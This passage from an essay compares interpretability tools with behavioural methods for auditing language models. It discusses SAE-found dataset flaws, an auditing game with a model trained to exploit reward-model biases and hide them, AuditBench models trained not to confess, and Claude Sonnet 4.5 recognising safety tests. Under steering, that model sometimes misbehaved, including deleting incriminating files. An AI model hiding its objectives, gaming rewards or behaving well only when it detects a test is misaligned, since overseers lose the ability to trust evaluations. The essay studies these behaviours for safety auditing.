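Samuel Marks defends interpretability on related grounds, but he guessed that only about 35% of its expected value comes from finding problems nobody anticipated. He expects more from cases where people lack data that isolates the problem, even if they can name it. One of his examples is a model that tells people what they already think is correct instead of what the model represents as correct. The two behaviors produce the same answers whenever the person and the model agree, so those examples can't separate them.

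He values SHIFT for the same reason, and isn't sure that interpretability was useful for discovering the gender signal.

The division between known and unknown concepts doesn't quite cover this case. The concept is known, but the probing comparisons in which SAEs did worse all included labels for it. Those comparisons are therefore not evidence for or against Marks's view.

### Flaws in two datasets

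The study that compared probes on 113 datasets also used SAE features to look for faults in the data. One of the datasets, CoLA, labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to be active on ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences did look ungrammatical. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority verdict contradicted the dataset's label 25% of the time. Native speakers had disagreed with 13% of the labels in an earlier check, so some of the 25% is probably error by the language models.

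The other dataset mixes text by people with text by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers looked at how the texts ended and found that ChatGPT's more often ended in a full stop and people's in a space, so a classifier could score well on this dataset without learning anything about style.

They then found both faults again with ordinary probes. Logistic regression on raw activations also identified mislabelled CoLA sentences. For the second dataset, they ran the trained probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Counting the last characters of the texts in each class would have been an even simpler way to find that fault.

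This result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it seems, because the researchers ran the baselines after learning from the SAE what to look for. They also thought SAE features were much easier to use in practice, because public tools already attach labels and example texts to each one. An ordinary probe gives a single direction that mixes every useful signal, so they doubted that their baseline would have revealed the punctuation if it had been only the second or third strongest signal.

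The CoLA results hint at a real advantage for the single feature. On sentences with apparently wrong labels, it agreed with the majority verdict more often than a probe on 128 features did, and the probe did considerably better than logistic regression. A fitted probe learns from the wrong labels as well as the right ones, whereas using a single feature involves almost no fitting. But all three methods were about equally accurate over the whole test, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

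Automatic labels can also create false leads. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label described the names of researchers and scientific authors. Someone who trusted the label might have looked for a fault the dataset doesn't have.

### The hidden-objective game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and investigators try to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and other researchers at Anthropic ran such a game with four human teams. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found this hidden objective.

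The investigators had easier ways to find the cause than looking inside the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that they received a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious, so some of the solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search". A company auditing its own model has the training data, so searching it is a legitimate method. But a fault that arises by accident probably won't come with documents that describe it.

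Some purely behavioural methods also worked. A chat model learns to withhold information when it writes as the assistant, so an investigator can have it write other kinds of text. Asking the original model to continue a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits revealed information about the biases in 11.4% of samples. At that rate, there is a 91% chance that at least one of 20 samples will reveal some.

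Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and made it harder to catch by training it not to confess. Automated questioning and the third-person trick then revealed almost nothing. They next examined the model with a public SAE. The SAE in the original game had been trained on the invented documents, which made the job easier. They summed each feature's activation at the start of the assistant's turn across all prompts in one of the model's training sets, and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

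One feature was active exactly where the model exploited a bias, whether by recommending a film, urging the user to vote or adding pointless decimal places. It was also active on the documents about the biases. An auditor would hope to find a link like this between such different behaviors.

The researchers already knew the answer, and they say they don't know whether an auditor would have recognised the feature, because they didn't run an auditing game. In the original Llama, the feature responds mostly to chemistry and other technical writing, so its usual label would have misled an auditor. The procedure also used the model's own training prompts.

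Anthropic later gave the original game to an AI investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the investigator succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many investigators in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. At a 13% success rate, just four independent runs would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so recognising the right answer among the wrong ones seems to be a large part of the difficulty.

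### Internal and behavioural tools compared

*AuditBench* turns the game into a benchmark. It has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained in one of two ways not to confess its behaviour. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

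| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text completion with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is a second language model that writes many varied prompts for the investigator.

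Tools that use the model's internals did worse than the best behavioural ones. On the easiest group of models, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while text completion with a helper reached 86.6%. On models with the stricter training against confession, the internal tools lowered success by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any group.

Internal tools did help in one case, a model with a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with an SAE, whose features drew the agent's attention to AI governance. But two of the behavioural tools that used a helper each succeeded in 15. Another model praised everything Anthropic's researchers showed it while treating other people normally. No internal tool exposed this, but having the model write the user's messages did, because it invented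 users who said they worked at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues also describe how a tool can surface good evidence without helping the agent. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and never found the cheating. Steering towards honesty hurt the investigation, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those.

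This is the broadest comparison so far, but it doesn't quite isolate the difference between examining a model's internals and examining its behaviour. Nearly all of the behavioural tools' advantage came from a helper model, and without it they were no better than chat. The SAE tool had no helper and read activations on 50 generic prompts, which might never activate a bias about particular laws. A fairer comparison would have given the SAE tool a helper that wrote prompts and then reported the features active on them.

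The way researchers plant the fault also affects which methods find it. Raw text completion suits models that learned from documents, since it lets them continue the kind of text they trained on. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which tests models with planted racial and gender biases, reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model describes its bias and how often an auditor with only behavioural tools finds it. A benchmark made up mostly of models that readily describe their faults will therefore favour methods that rely on questioning the model.

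A recent result published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, is more favorable to internal tools. It concerns the method mentioned earlier that translates activations into ordinary language. On an automated auditing benchmark, agents with these translations outperformed the baselines and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. The method's inventors ran the test, but it suggests that the poor results of internal tools in *AuditBench* may have had as much to do with how hard their output was to read as with what the activations contained.

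### When a model recognises the test

Unlike those faults, which were all planted, the problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 arose naturally. The model often recognised safety tests and said so, and good behaviour on a test it has recognised is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

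This was visible in the model's answers, so nobody needed an SAE to discover it. As described earlier, Anthropic's researchers tried to find out how much it affected the model's behaviour, including when the model didn't mention it, by subtracting directions that seemed to represent the idea of a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists ten SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four directions from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

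| Test | Model said it was a test, unsteered | Misaligned, unsteered | Misaligned, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a temptation to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% that people usually quote is the highest of 14 results. On the first test, every direction made the model mention testing less often, but most produced misbehaviour in only 0–5% of scenarios. The highest result is partly luck, and even taken alone, eight cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5% to 15%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios, so we can't tell from these data which model behaves better there once the newer one stops noticing the test. Sonnet 4 did clearly worse on research sabotage, with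 a rate over 40%.

Any strong push on the activations might make a model misbehave, so Anthropic repeated the first test with ten randomly chosen SAE features, scaled to the same length as the selected ones. The random features reduced talk of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions. This is a good control for the SAE features, but a weaker one for the directions from contrasting prompts, which had different lengths and included the most effective direction.

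The random features also don't rule out a direction that mixes awareness of tests with something about ethics. Subtracting that direction would remove some of the model's ethical restraint along with its awareness of tests. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely, since neither the prompts nor the features' example texts mention good or bad conduct, but can't exclude it. In one transcript, the steered model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic's researchers suggest that steering may have made the model take every available action, or may just have impaired its reasoning.

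The researchers looked for the same effect in an earlier version of the model, without steering. Among answers that didn't mention testing, activity in the relevant features predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. Awareness of being tested therefore seems to explain some of the good behaviour, but far from all of it.

The standard remedy would be more realistic tests. The DeepMind team grants that improving the data is often enough, but it considers sufficiently realistic tests very difficult to build, at least in the long run. For example, a model can recognise text that another model wrote, which rules out most easy ways of making such tests. The team couldn't think of any method it expected to work better than steering here. A simple baseline is to add "The following is a real scenario" to the prompt, though a suspicious model might take that as another sign of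 a test.

Realistic tests now look slightly more feasible. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A measure of how well its test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated did not change significantly. Better data can therefore remove some clues that a conversation is a test, but many remain, and newer models seem better at spotting them. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

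This example supports Marks's position more than that of Peng and colleagues. The researchers could name the concept but had no realistic tests that isolated it, and they got a usable direction from two short prompts without an SAE.

### What a fair trial would measure

Methods for discovering unknown causes are harder to compare than probes, which researchers can score on the same labels. Once researchers know that the full stops are the problem, almost any method can find them, so a baseline they run afterwards has an unfair advantage. Omitting the baseline is worse, because every discovery then seems to require the tool that made it. A fair comparison needs investigators who don't know the answer, so each person can attempt a given problem only once.

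Another difficulty is that nobody knows how many faults a real model has. Planting the faults solves this problem, but the results then depend on how they were planted, as *AuditBench* shows.

A reasonable trial would assign investigators to toolkits at random and give them the same model, data and hours. It would count confirmed problems and also the time lost on false leads. These invented results show why both matter, assuming two hours to check each lead:

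| Invented data | Behavioural tools | Behavioural and internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of searching | 40 | 40 |
| Leads | 12 | 40 |
| Hours of checking | 24 | 80 |
| Confirmed problems | 6 | 8 |
| Hours per confirmed problem | 10.7 | 15 |

The internal tools found more problems but took longer per problem. A developer with plenty of staff might still want them, especially if the extra problems were serious. *AuditBench* can't measure this trade-off, because it scores a run with one right guess and nine wrong ones the same as a run with one right guess and no wrong ones.

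Researchers have to confirm a lead with evidence from outside the method that produced it. They can change the prompt and check whether the predicted behaviour appears or disappears, or label a sample by hand and check whether it shows the predicted pattern. The DeepMind team also recommends this and warns against validation phrased purely in terms of interpretability.

The overlap between the two groups' findings would also be informative. If both groups found four of the same problems in the invented table, they found ten different problems between them. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two such samples by multiplying the counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 6 × 8 ÷ 4 = 12, so about two problems would remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if both groups tend to find the same easy problems. A small overlap would be the best argument for internal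 tools, even if they found fewer problems in total, because it would show that they find problems the other tools miss.
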